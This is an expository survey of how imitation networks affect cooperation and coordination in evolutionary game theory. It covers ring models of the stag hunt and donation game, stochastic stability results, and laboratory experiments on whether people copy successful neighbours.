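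Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, studied this problem in a model where both individuals and whole groups reproduce. The groups, each with n individuals, form a ring. In some steps, an individual reproduces and replaces a member of its own group, and cooperators are less likely to reproduce because they bear a cost c. In other steps, a group reproduces and its copy replaces another group. Groups with more cooperators are more likely to reproduce, by an amount that depends on b. Neighbouring groups also sometimes exchange individuals.

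Akdeniz and van Veelen compared two versions. In the global version, a new group can replace any group with equal probability. In the local version, it almost always replaces one of its parent group's two neighbours. Let F be the relatedness between members of the same group, which plays the same role here as in the Price equation, and F₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. If p and q are the probabilities of individual and group reproduction in each step, the conditions for a large number of groups under weak selection are

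global: b/c > (p/q) × (1 − F)/(nF)

local: b/c > (p/q) × (1 − F)/[n(F − F₁)].

Local competition subtracts F₁ because a cooperative group tends to displace groups that are also cooperative. With F = 0.36 and F₁ = 0.2, the threshold is 2.25 times as high as under global competition. This comparison holds F fixed, but local replacement also tends to make members of the same group more alike, which offsets part of the increase. Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that the local threshold is still higher whenever there are more than three groups. Their simulations with stronger selection show a similar gap.

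The advantage of group competition disappears only if members of neighbouring groups are as closely related as members of the same group. Competition between related groups is the group-level version of the local competition that cancels the benefit of helping relatives on a network. Researchers have used differences between groups in real populations to calculate how large the benefit to a group must be for costly cooperation to evolve. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that the usual method assumes that each group competes equally with all the others. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, the method overstates how favourable the conditions are for cooperation.

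## Imitating the best performer on a ring

Most of the copying rules so far involve chance. Ifti and colleagues had players on a square lattice adopt the investment of the highest earner they could see. On a ring, this rule is simple enough to work out by hand. In the examples below, everyone plays with the two people next to them and adds up the two payoffs. Then all players simultaneously copy the highest earner among themselves and the people they can see. If they can see one step away, they see only their two partners, so the interaction and imitation networks are the same. If they can see two steps away, they also see two people they don't play with.

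Under the death-birth rule with weak selection, the second step would raise the b/c required for cooperation on a long ring from 2 to 4. When players copy the best performer, the second step can help or harm cooperation, depending on the game and on how cooperators and defectors are arranged at the start.

### Three stag hunters

The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau, who described hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, and who are tempted to run after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, treats it as a model of the social contract and uses these payoffs:

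| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, nobody gains by hunting hare when their partner hunts stag. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so the difficulty is trusting the partner to hunt stag too. Economists call such a game a coordination game, and a state in which everyone uses the same strategy a convention. The stag convention is efficient because everyone earns more in it. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt either animal (3, compared with 2 for hunting stag).

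If players on a ring choose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, hare hunting spreads. A stag hunter at the edge of a block has one partner of each kind and would earn 4 by hunting stag but 6 by hunting hare, so every block of stag hunters shrinks from both ends. As Skyrms recounts, the economist Glenn Ellison found that a population with a small chance of error spends most of its time hunting hare. It also reaches that state much faster on a ring than when partners meet at random.

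Suppose that three adjacent players on the ring hunt stag and everyone else hunts hare. The middle stag hunter has two stag-hunting partners and earns 8, while the two at the edges have only one each and earn 4. Every hare hunter earns 6.

If players see only one step away, nobody switches. The hare hunter next to the block earns 6 and sees a stag hunter earning only 4, so it keeps hunting hare. The stag hunter at the edge sees that hare hunter earning 6, but also sees the middle stag hunter earning 8, so it keeps hunting stag. If players see two steps away, the hare hunter next to the block also sees the middle stag hunter and switches. The hare hunter one place further out can't see the middle stag hunter, so it doesn't switch yet. The block therefore grows by one on each side per round until everybody hunts stag.

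### Three cooperators and one defector

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a block of three cooperators behaves in the same way. The next table compares the payoffs.

| Block of three | Middle of the block | Edge of the block | First outsider | Outsiders further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunters among hare hunters | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Cooperators among defectors | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If players can see one step away, the first defector sees only a cooperator who earns 1, and the block of cooperators stays the same size. If they can see two steps away, that defector also sees the middle cooperator, who earns 4, and the block grows by one on each side per round. Both results require the middle cooperator's payoff, 2b − 2c, to exceed the first defector's, b, so b/c must be above 2. The example's ratio of 3 is high enough here, but it would be too low for the death-birth rule with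 four role models.

The two games differ when the roles are reversed. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters earns 6, less than the 8 that most stag hunters earn. With one step of sight, the hare hunter sees nobody earning 8 and keeps hunting hare, but nobody copies this choice. With two steps, the hare hunter sees players earning 8 and switches back to stag.

A lone defector among cooperators earns 6, more than any cooperator can earn, so everyone who sees the defector copies defection. If players see only their immediate neighbors, the lone defector becomes a block of three. The outer two now have only one cooperating partner each and earn 3. The cooperators next to them also see cooperators who earn 4, so defection spreads no further.

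When players can see two steps along the ring, there are five defectors after the first round. The outermost two earn 3 and can see a cooperator who earns 4, so they switch back to cooperating. The next two do the same a round later. The middle defector is then alone again and earns 6, and the cycle starts over. On a long ring, the number of defectors therefore repeats the sequence 1, 5, 3.

| Steps of sight | Defectors in successive rounds |
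|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 3, 3, … |
| 2 | 1, 5, 3, 1, 5, 3, … |
| 3 | 1, 7, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 9, 3, 0 |

With three or more steps, the outbreak of defection is larger but ends, because even the middle one of the last three defectors can see a cooperator with a high payoff. All three switch to cooperation in the same round, leaving nobody to exploit the cooperators.

Such results depend heavily on all players revising their strategies at once. When players can see two steps along the ring, a block of three cooperators takes over a ring of 101 players, because the number of defectors falls by two each round, from 98 to zero. On a ring of 100, the number falls from 97 to one, and the last defector then starts the cycle.

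If players revise one at a time, a lone defector never disappears. If a neighbour copies the defector, both earn 3 and would switch back to cooperation when revising. But once one of them does, the other is a lone defector again and earns 6. Defection can also jump past a player, but only if players can see more than one step away. If a cooperator two steps away copies the defector, the two defectors do not play each other, so each earns 6. Another cooperator two steps further on may then copy the second defector, and so on around the ring. The cooperators left in between each have two defecting partners and soon defect as well.

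### Altruists who recover from mistakes

With one step of sight, a defector in these examples never switches back, because any cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1, while the defector earns at least 3. If players occasionally make mistakes, each lone mistake within a block of cooperators creates a lasting gap of up to three defectors, but starting a new block of cooperators among defectors takes three adjacent mistakes. The same is true of hare hunters, who also never switch with one step of sight.

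Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked found in *Altruists, Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model* (1996; journal version 1998) that cooperators on a ring can withstand such mistakes. Their players also see only their two partners, but they compare the average payoff of each strategy, including their own payoff, instead of copying the highest earner. An altruist gives each neighbour a benefit of 1 at a total cost of C, which corresponds to 2c/b in the donation game.

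Averaging lets defectors switch back to cooperation. With b = 5 and c = 1, the first defector next to a block of cooperators earns 5 and the defector behind it earns nothing, so defection averages 2.5. The cooperator at the edge earns 3, so the first defector switches. Cooperators at the edge keep cooperating, because they and the cooperator behind them average 5.5, while the one defector they see earns 5. With b = 3, the cooperators' average at the edge would be 2.5 against the defector's 3, and the block would disappear. Cooperators survive if C is below 1/2, which means b/c is above 4. This is also the weak-selection threshold for the imitation rule on a long ring.

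When C is below 1/2, the population ends up as all altruists, all egoists, or blocks of at least three altruists separated by small groups of egoists. Each group of egoists either stays at two or alternates between one and three. If any altruists survive, they therefore make up at least 60 per cent of the population, averaged over a cycle. When players start as altruists or egoists at random, the chance that altruism dies out approaches zero as the ring gets longer.

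Rare mistakes help the altruists further. A lone egoist among altruists can grow into a block of at most three egoists, but three adjacent altruists among egoists can spread around the ring. Three mistakes are therefore enough to bring altruism into a population of egoists, while removing it takes a number of mistakes proportional to the size of the ring. As mistakes become rarer, a sufficiently large population spends almost all its time in states with at least 60 per cent altruists. Economists call the states that remain in this limit stochastically stable.

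Eshel and colleagues also let everyone play with and observe two people on each side. In the range of costs they studied, altruism sometimes did worse when its cost was lower. With these four neighbors, their cost C equals 4c/b, which gives the following ranges.

| b/c with four partners | Altruists in mixed end states | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 4.8 | At least 5/9 | Only states with altruists |
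| 4.8 to 5.33 | At least 1/2 | All egoists |

When altruism greatly reduces the altruist's own payoff, only blocks of five or more altruists survive, and these are hard to destroy. When the reduction is smaller, blocks of three can also survive. A series of single mistakes can then fill the ring with short blocks and fluctuating gaps, until one more mistake in the right place wipes out the altruists. But the series has to be very particular, and it becomes less likely as the ring grows. If the population becomes large before mistakes become rare, the argument that everyone ends up an egoist fails. Eshel and colleagues say they distrust any long-run prediction that depends on which happens first, and by that standard the second row of the table is much less reliable than the first.

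The same model covers people who harm their neighbours for their own gain, whom the authors call hooligans. The outcome depends only on the ratio of the difference in private cost to the difference in the effect on neighbours. With two partners and a ratio below 1/2, egoists survive among hooligans for the same reason that altruists survive among egoists.

### How the efficient convention spreads

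The growing block of stag hunters is a simple case of a more general result. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008), in *Contagion and efficiency*, studied coordination games on arbitrary networks where people interact with their neighbours and also observe some others. They found that the efficient action can spread from a small group to everyone, even if the alternative is risk-dominant, provided interaction is not too global and information travels far enough.

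The survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives the argument for a ring. Suppose everyone plays with k people on each side and sees at least one step further. In any block of 2k + 1 players who use the efficient strategy, the middle one has only efficient partners and earns the game's highest possible payoff. The players just outside the block see this and switch, so the block keeps growing. A population can therefore move from the inefficient convention to the efficient one after 2k + 1 mistakes.

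The way back is harder. As long as one block of 2k + 1 efficient players survives, it will spread again, so mistakes have to break every such block at about the same time. This takes at least N/(2k + 1) mistakes. The efficient convention is the only stochastically stable one if the second number is larger than the first, which means

N > (2k + 1)².

When each player in the stag hunt has two partners, a ring of ten players is enough. It takes three mistakes to start a growing block of stag hunters, but at least four to break up all the blocks of three.

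The same comparison gives a sufficient condition for other networks. The efficient convention is the long-run outcome if the number of interaction neighbourhoods that can fit into the network without sharing a member exceeds the number of players in the smallest neighbourhood. This is because the efficient convention can spread once mistakes establish it in a single small neighbourhood, while removing it requires at least one mistake in each of the separate neighbourhoods.

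If players see only their partners, the outcome depends on how many partners they have. Weidenholzer reports that the risk-dominant convention prevails when players have one partner on each side. In the stag hunt, hare hunters then never switch, and single mistakes can gradually turn a ring of stag hunters into a ring of hare hunters. But with three partners on each side, a block of six stag hunters grows, even though players still see only their partners. The first hare hunter outside the block earns 18 and can see a stag hunter who has five stag-hunting partners and earns 20. With two partners on each side, the corresponding players both earn 12. In every coordination game of this kind, the efficient convention prevails once players have enough partners, if the population is large enough. Players can therefore find a success worth copying either by seeing beyond their partners or by having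 enough partners.

Having more partners does not help in a game where the person who makes the least effort determines the result for the whole group. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010), in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*, studied such games as a model of a firm. An employee's payoff is the lowest effort in the employee's neighbourhood, minus a cost for the employee's own effort. If employees learn only from the people they work with, the lowest effort prevails on every network. The first employee to reduce effort lowers the result equally for their colleagues but has a smaller effort cost, and is therefore the best performer those colleagues can see.

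If employees also hear about other teams, in the coffee room or through an employee-of-the-month award, they may learn of a team in which everyone works hard and earns more than the slacker. The highest effort then prevails if there are more separate neighbourhoods than people in the smallest one. If the smallest neighbourhood has more people than there are separate neighbourhoods, the lowest effort prevails despite the additional information. The authors conclude that a firm needs to make success visible and to be fairly decentralised.

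Skyrms describes another way stag hunters can become visible. In a model he developed with Robin Pemantle, members of a small group are more likely to choose a partner again after a good payoff. Stag hunters therefore learn to meet other stag hunters, and hare hunters end up meeting each other. Occasionally, a player copies the best performer in the whole group, so here too people copy from a wider circle than the one they mostly play in. If partnerships adapt quickly and strategies slowly, stag hunting takes over. If players choose the best reply to their last partner instead of copying the best performer, the group splits permanently into stag hunters and hare hunters who never meet.

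### Why wider sight can end cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, information from further away can have the opposite effect. Stark and Behrens (2009) argue in *An Evolutionary Edge of Knowing Less* that a large span of information can end cooperation in a population that imitates success. They call this the "curse" of global information.

If one player defects on a ring of ten in the earlier donation game, and everyone sees three steps in each direction, the next round has seven defectors and three cooperators. The middle cooperator earns 4, so the defectors within sight of that player return to cooperation, and two rounds later everyone cooperates. With four steps of sight, nine players defect in the next round, and the remaining cooperator loses 2 and switches to defection. In general, at b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation recovers only if at least three cooperators are out of the lone defector's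 sight. Four steps of sight do no lasting damage on a ring of a thousand, so the outcome in this example depends on how much of the population can see a single successful player.

The opposite conclusions about information come mainly from the payoffs. Copying the best performer spreads whatever strategy produces the highest payoff in view. In the stag hunt, the highest possible payoff is 8, and only a stag hunter with two stag-hunting partners can earn it. When people can see farther, more of them see this stag hunter. In the donation game, the highest possible payoff is 2b, and only a defector with two cooperating partners can earn it. Raising b does not change this, because a cooperator with two cooperating partners earns 2b − 2c, which is always less.

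In the donation game, the effect of wider sight depends on the starting state, because only a defector between two cooperators gets the top payoff. In a solid block of defectors, nobody has two cooperating neighbours, so the best performer in view is a cooperator inside the neighbouring block, and wider sight helps cooperation. A lone defector in a cooperative population has the top payoff from the start, so wider sight initially helps defection. In the stag hunt, a block of three stag hunters grows when people can see two steps away, whether the hare hunters elsewhere on the ring form one long block or many short ones.

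Mengel (2008), in *Conformism and cooperation in a local interaction model*, examined how this affects the result of Eshel and colleagues. Her players also compare average payoffs, but only a few revise their strategies at a time, and they may observe players beyond their own partners. If they observe only their partners, cooperation can survive in the long run when the payoff from mutual cooperation is high enough. With one partner on each side, her condition for stopping a single defector becomes b/c above 4 in the donation game, the same as before. If players observe anyone beyond their partners, full defection is the only stochastically stable state, however large b/c is.

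Her proof uses the jumps described earlier. Suppose everyone plays with one neighbor on each side and sees two on each side, and player 2 defects by mistake. At b = 3 and c = 1, player 4 sees one defector who earns 6 and four cooperators, including player 4, who earn 3.25 on average. Player 4 switches to defection, then player 6 copies player 4, and so on. The defectors don't play each other until the cooperators between them switch too, so their payoffs stay high as defection spreads. One mistake can therefore destroy cooperation, but it takes at least two to restore it.

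However, this path requires players to revise their strategies in a particular order. If player 3 revises before player 4 and copies player 2, the two defectors play each other and earn only 3 each. Nobody who sees these payoffs has a reason to change strategy, so defection stops at two players. The longer the ring, the less likely players are to revise in the right order. Mengel lets mistakes become rare on a ring of fixed size, so her result has the same weakness that Eshel and colleagues found in their result for altruism that requires little sacrifice. It shows that cooperation can collapse after one mistake, but not that this is likely in a large population.

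### Conformism

Mengel then added conformism, a preference for common behaviour. Players switch only if the other strategy's average payoff exceeds that of their own by more than

m(1 − 2x),

where x is the share of people in view, including the player, who use the other strategy, and m is the strength of conformism. A rare strategy has to pay considerably more before anyone adopts it. If the other strategy is in the majority, the expression is negative, and players may adopt it even though it pays less.

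When players can see two steps in each direction and the payoffs stay the same, a cooperator next to a lone defector sees defection earn 3.5 more than cooperation. Only one of the five players in view defects, so the cooperator switches only if 3.5 is greater than 0.6m, which requires m to be below about 5.8. The defector sees the same payoff difference and also has four cooperators among the five players in view, so it returns to cooperation if m is above that value. If m is 6, the cooperator therefore keeps cooperating and the defector switches back.

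Conformism also protects a population of defectors against a lone cooperator, but a block of three cooperators can still grow at m = 6. The first defector outside the block sees two cooperators who average 2.5 and three defectors, including itself, who average 1. The difference of 1.5 exceeds the required 1.2, which is small because cooperators are only slightly in the minority there. Mengel proved that full cooperation is the only stochastically stable state on the ring if conformism is strong enough, whether or not people see beyond their partners.

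Strong conformism prevents defection from jumping to isolated places, so defection has to spread in blocks, where defectors meet each other and earn little. Seeing further then favours cooperation, because players can look deeper into blocks of cooperators and defectors and compare their payoffs. Less conformism is required when players see further.

Mengel also found the effect in networks of several stars with linked hubs. Without conformism, full defection is the long-run outcome even if people see only their partners, because a defecting hub earns so much that other hubs copy it. With strong conformism, the outer members follow their own hub, and hubs do not copy a defecting hub while their own outer members cooperate. Full cooperation is then the only stable outcome if people see beyond their partners, but full defection is also stable if they don't.

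### Efficient conventions in simulations

The theorems describe what happens when mistakes are extremely rare and the population has unlimited time. To test how far the theorems' conclusions hold outside this limit, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, ran about 1.12 million simulations of a coordination game on rings of 20 to 60 players who copied the best performer in view. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds and used a random combination of settings, including how far players could see, how many people they could play with and a mistake rate between 1 and 10 per cent.

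Players who used the efficient strategy earned 1 against each other and 0 against players who used the risk-dominant strategy. Those who used the risk-dominant strategy earned 0.7 against each other and 0.5 against players who used the efficient one. The next table gives the share of time on the efficient convention, out of the periods in which everyone used the same strategy.

| Condition | Met | Not met |
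|---|---|---|
| Players see further than they play | 74.7% | 39.0% |
| N is above (2k + 1)² | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| Both of the above | 99.2% | 51.1% |

Together, the two conditions almost guarantee efficiency, as the theory predicts, even though mistakes were fairly common. Populations that failed at least one condition still spent about half the time on the efficient convention, so the conditions are not necessary. Once players could observe others beyond those they played with, extending their view further brought no additional gain.

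Having more partners made the efficient convention less likely. This is consistent with the theorem that the efficient convention prevails when players have enough partners, because the theorem also requires the population to be large compared with the neighbourhoods. The condition is N > (2k + 1)², where N is the number of players and k is the number of partners on each side, so a ring of 60 fails it once k reaches 4.

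Playing more often with the same set of potential partners had the same negative effect. When people meet only a few others in each round, two players who use the efficient strategy may meet only each other. They then earn the highest possible average payoff, and others copy them. Weidenholzer describes an extreme case in which everyone meets one random partner per round and can observe the whole population. Two stag hunters who meet are then enough to convert everybody.

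How players broke ties and whether they all revised at once made almost no difference. In the donation game, by contrast, the order of revision can determine whether a lone defector disappears or takes over. The starting state did matter. Runs spent 74.0 per cent of the counted time on the efficient convention when most players began with the efficient strategy, and 37.1 per cent when most began with the alternative. The starting state apparently still affected many populations after 200,000 rounds. The effects of population size, sight and number of partners remained when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accounted for the initial shares.

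Copying the best performer can also lead to efficient conventions on other networks. *The dynamics of norms and conventions under local interactions and imitation* (Ille, 2014) found that players on a square lattice are, under certain conditions, very likely to coordinate on the efficient convention even when it is the riskier one. *Imitation and Efficient Contagion* (2014) found that cycles, which are closed loops of links, are important for the spread of the efficient strategy, while dense clusters with few links between them tend to resist it. The strategy is more likely to spread when players can observe others besides the partners they play with.

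## Laboratory experiments on whom people copy

The models lead to opposite conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about whom people copy and how. Experimenters can test these assumptions by controlling whom each subject plays with and what they see, then recording what the subject does next.

Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007), in *Imitation*, kept the game the same and changed only whom people could see. Their subjects ran firms in a market. Some saw the rivals they had just competed with, while others saw people in the same position in other markets. The game creates a conflict similar to the one in a prisoner's dilemma, because the firms earn most if all of them hold back their output, but each can gain by producing more.

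### Three firms and a falling price

Each of three firms chooses how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its output times the price.

If each firm produces 20, the price is 60 and each earns 1,200, which maximizes their joint profit. If each produces 30, the price is 30 and each earns 900. This is the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its output alone. If each produces 40, the price falls to zero and no firm earns anything. Customers would prefer this last outcome, so cooperation here means that the firms cooperate at the customers' expense.

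The next table shows what happens when all firms in all markets produce the same amount and one of them changes its output.

| Everyone produces | One firm switches to | It earns | Its rivals earn | Its counterparts earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 36 | 864 | 720 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 300 | 400 | 0 |

In the second row, the firm that raises its output earns 36 less, but each of its rivals earns 180 less. If firms see only their rivals, the firm looks successful and its rivals copy it. Output rises until everyone produces 40. A firm that then cuts back to 30 earns 300 instead of nothing, but its rivals earn 400, so it returns to 40. Spite survives on the square lattice for the same reason.

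If firms see only their counterparts, the second and third rows have the opposite result. The firm that moves from 30 to 36 earns less than its counterparts, so they don't copy it, while the firm that moves from 40 to 30 earns more, so they do. Each change that earns a firm more than its counterparts also raises the value of the three outputs multiplied together and by the price. This value is highest when everyone produces 30, so successive changes of this kind lead there. Low output doesn't last under either arrangement, because a firm that raises its output, as in the first row, earns more than both its rivals and its counterparts.

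Players in this game therefore cooperate less when they copy their opponents than when they copy their counterparts in other groups, but even copying counterparts leads only to the Nash equilibrium, not the best joint outcome.

Two economists had already predicted these outcomes separately. In Fernando Vega-Redondo's model, firms copy the best rival and end up at an output of 40, while in Karl Schlag's they copy counterparts, with a probability that depends on the difference in profit, and end up at 30. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that the difference comes from whether people copy rivals or counterparts. This holds whenever people never switch to an action that did worse than their own, have some chance of copying the best one they see, and occasionally make mistakes. But under another of Schlag's rules, by which people sometimes copy a less successful action, any output can prevail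 whether they see rivals or counterparts.

### What people did in the market game

The experiment took place in Bonn in 2002, with 162 subjects in 18 populations of nine. Each population had three people in each of three fixed roles. In each of 60 rounds, a computer randomly formed three markets with one person from each role, so people with the same role never competed with each other.

Subjects chose among five actions, labelled a to e, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. They knew that their payoff depended on their own choice and those of two others, but not how. After each round, subjects in a third of the populations saw the actions and profits of their two rivals, those in another third saw the actions and profits of their two counterparts, and those in the remaining third saw both, along with the average profit in the population. In the first two treatments, everyone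 had two rivals per round and two role models, who were the same people in the first treatment and different people in the second.

| People saw | Predicted output | Average output, rounds 31–60 | Average profit, rounds 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their rivals | 40 | 33.6 | 605 |
| Both | Between 30 and 40 | 32.3 | 691 |
| Their counterparts | 30 | 30.7 | 805 |

The order is as predicted, and the differences between adjacent rows are statistically significant. Profits did not differ significantly in the first round, before anyone had seen any results.

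However, seeing rivals has a much smaller effect than theory predicts. Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated players who copied the best performer 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. With rivals visible, these simulated players earned an average of 205 in the second half of the game, about a third of what human players earned.

The output of 30.7 in the last row is also weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because someone choosing among the five actions at random would produce 29.8 on average. According to the 2003 working paper by Apesteguia and colleagues, the outputs of individual subjects in this treatment had an average variance of 53 in the second half, close to the 57 expected from random choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that seeing rivals raises output than that seeing counterparts teaches people to produce 30.

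Individual decisions confirm that subjects imitated, though far from always. Subjects either chose the best action they could see or kept their own in 59 per cent of decisions when they saw their rivals, and in 48 per cent when they saw their counterparts. Random choice would give about 35 per cent. About a tenth of all subjects did so in more than 80 per cent of their decisions. Subjects were also more likely to copy when the gap between the best profit they could see and their own was larger.

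People copied rivals more than counterparts. This is surprising because subjects didn't know that all three roles had the same payoffs, so a counterpart's success was the better guide to what they could earn. Of the 54 people who saw both, 30 said that their rivals' profits had influenced them and only 19 mentioned their counterparts' profits. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that evolution may have primed people to copy those with whom they compete for the same resources, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

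Sixty rounds may also be too few to show where behaviour settles. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran a similar market for 1,200 rounds and showed subjects every rival's output and profit. The markets became highly competitive within 50 rounds, as the theory predicts, but after about 100 rounds output began to fall, eventually dropping far below the Nash level. Subjects had stopped copying the most successful rival and had started to match each other's output, among other things. With enough experience, then, people can learn that copying rivals harms them.

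The market result does not carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma. In the market, copying counterparts keeps output from rising above the Nash level because it removes the advantage of harming rivals. In the donation game, the Nash equilibrium is already full defection. If partners change at random, a lone defector among cooperators earns more than both its partners and its counterparts in other groups, so defection spreads whichever of them people copy. Copying outsiders can help cooperation in that game only if something keeps cooperators together, as in Choi's groups.

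### Do people copy better-paid neighbours?

Most experiments with the prisoner's dilemma on networks have tested whether people copy success at all. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, placed 400 students in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges. In each round, every student chose one action towards all four neighbours and then saw their actions and payoffs. They played a donation game in which cooperating cost 10 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 30 cents, and each player also received 10 cents per game. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for 25 rounds, and in the other ten they changed every round.

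Fixing players' neighbours, which should allow cooperators to form clusters, made no difference to cooperation. It began at 70 per cent with fixed neighbours and 71 per cent with changing ones, then declined in much the same way. Weak-selection theory would not have predicted that cooperation would succeed in this experiment. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact death-birth condition requires b/c above 7, and here it was 3.

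At first, 62 per cent of choices matched those of someone who always copies the best performer in view, but with only two actions, random choice would match half the time. Traulsen and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which people either copy the best performer or choose at random. The fitted share of random choices started at 76 per cent and fell to about 30 per cent by the end. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated still switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, although they had no defector in view to copy. This much random switching breaks up clusters of cooperators before they can grow.

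Even the remaining evidence of imitation is ambiguous. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the same data and pointed out that the best-paid player in a neighbourhood was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, appeared to be copying the best performer. To correct for this, they kept each player's actions but assigned the players random neighbours, repeating the shuffle 10,000 times. Players' actual choices matched those of their best-paid neighbour only slightly more often than in the shuffled data, although the difference was statistically significant.

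A different rule, which researchers call moody conditional cooperation, described the choices better. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas people who had just defected were less likely to cooperate if many neighbours had. The rule depends on a person's own last action and what their neighbours did, but not on what anyone earned.

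The largest of these experiments gave a similar result. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had 1,229 people play at the same time on two networks. One was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours, the kind of unequal network on which many simulations find the most cooperation. Cooperation fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent on both networks, along nearly identical curves. Subjects could see their neighbours' payoffs per link, but the largest payoff difference they saw did not predict what they did next.

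Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) had predicted this result in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*. They simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. If people ignore payoffs, they don't copy a cluster of cooperators because it is successful.

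*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014) compared three lattice experiments and found no significant evidence that players copied the best performer or used pairwise comparison. All three experiments supported moody conditional cooperation.

### Hiding the neighbours' payoffs

These analyses infer from people's choices whether payoffs influenced them. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested this directly by hiding neighbours' payoffs from some subjects. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices. All saw what their neighbours had done, but only 80 also saw what their neighbours had earned.

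Cooperation fell from about 50 per cent to between 30 and 40 per cent whether or not people could see their neighbours' payoffs, and its distribution across subjects did not differ significantly between the two treatments. But people who saw payoffs were more likely to switch when a neighbour with the other strategy had earned much more. In the fitted model, their chance of switching rose about 2.4 times as steeply with the payoff difference as that of people who could not see payoffs. Since defectors usually earned more, seeing payoffs mainly encouraged defection.

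This is better evidence of payoff-based copying than the earlier analyses provide, because the treatments differed only in what people saw. However, Grujić and Lenaerts treated every decision as independent, which decisions by the same person or in the same session are not. There were only nine sessions, so the effect is less certain than the reported significance suggests. They also acknowledge that a large payoff gap may have provoked an emotional response instead of deliberate imitation.

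In an earlier ring experiment, which Grujić and Lenaerts discuss, Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel showed some people each neighbour's payoff and others only the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The two groups behaved alike. People could copy success using either kind of information, so this result does not rule out imitation.

Imitation may be easier to find in the market game because subjects there knew less about the payoffs. In Grujić and Lenaerts's experiment, the payoff table stayed on the screen, so people learned nothing new about the rules from a neighbour's earnings. In the market game, the profits of others were one of the few clues to which actions paid. The spread of a farming method may resemble the market game more closely, because a farmer cannot look up in advance what a new method will earn.

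In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) found that people maintained high, stable cooperation on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours (b/c > k). Grujić and Lenaerts chose a ratio of 5 with four neighbours to meet this condition, yet cooperation still declined. The exact threshold for 16 players is 7, which suggests that their lattice was too small for the simple rule. But neither experiment can confirm the theory behind the rule unless people also change strategy roughly as the theory assumes.

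Random switching may be part of how people learn. *Explaining human cooperation through a dual mechanism of individual and social learning* (2025) models it as trial and error, combined with learning from others, and reports that the two together can explain behaviour in several of the main experiments. In the model, trial and error promotes cooperation if people experiment less when satisfied with their earnings.

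### One network or two?

The market experiment is the strongest evidence here for modelling the two networks separately. All three treatments matched participants in the same way, but output differed because participants saw different people's results. A model in which people imitate only those they interact with cannot reproduce that difference. When people can see how others besides their partners are doing, researchers therefore need to measure whom they watch as well as whom they interact with.

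The network experiments with the prisoner's dilemma can't show whether people would copy those they don't play with, because subjects saw only the results of those they played with. That design is still standard. *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) describes experiments in which six participants share a network, and the links that determine payoffs also determine whose latest choices each person sees. No experiment with human subjects in preprints from 2025 and 2026 seems to have varied the interaction and observation networks separately in a social dilemma. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varies who observes whom, but among language-model agents.

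Such an experiment could use the design of the market game. People would play a donation game with fixed partners, and some would see their partners' earnings while others saw the earnings of people elsewhere in the network. The interaction and imitation networks could never be fully separated, though, because players who know their own payoff can work out how many of their partners cooperated and respond to that without seeing anyone else's results.

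Conditional cooperation is a response to partners rather than a way of copying success, so a model can't capture it by adding an imitation network or by merging the two networks. A model of people in these experiments would need a rule for how they respond to partners on the interaction network, and possibly a weaker tendency to copy successful people on a second network. Thresholds such as hg/l leave out the response to partners, so they poorly predict how people behave during an hour in a laboratory. They may be better suited to habits that spread over years, but these experiments are too short to test that.
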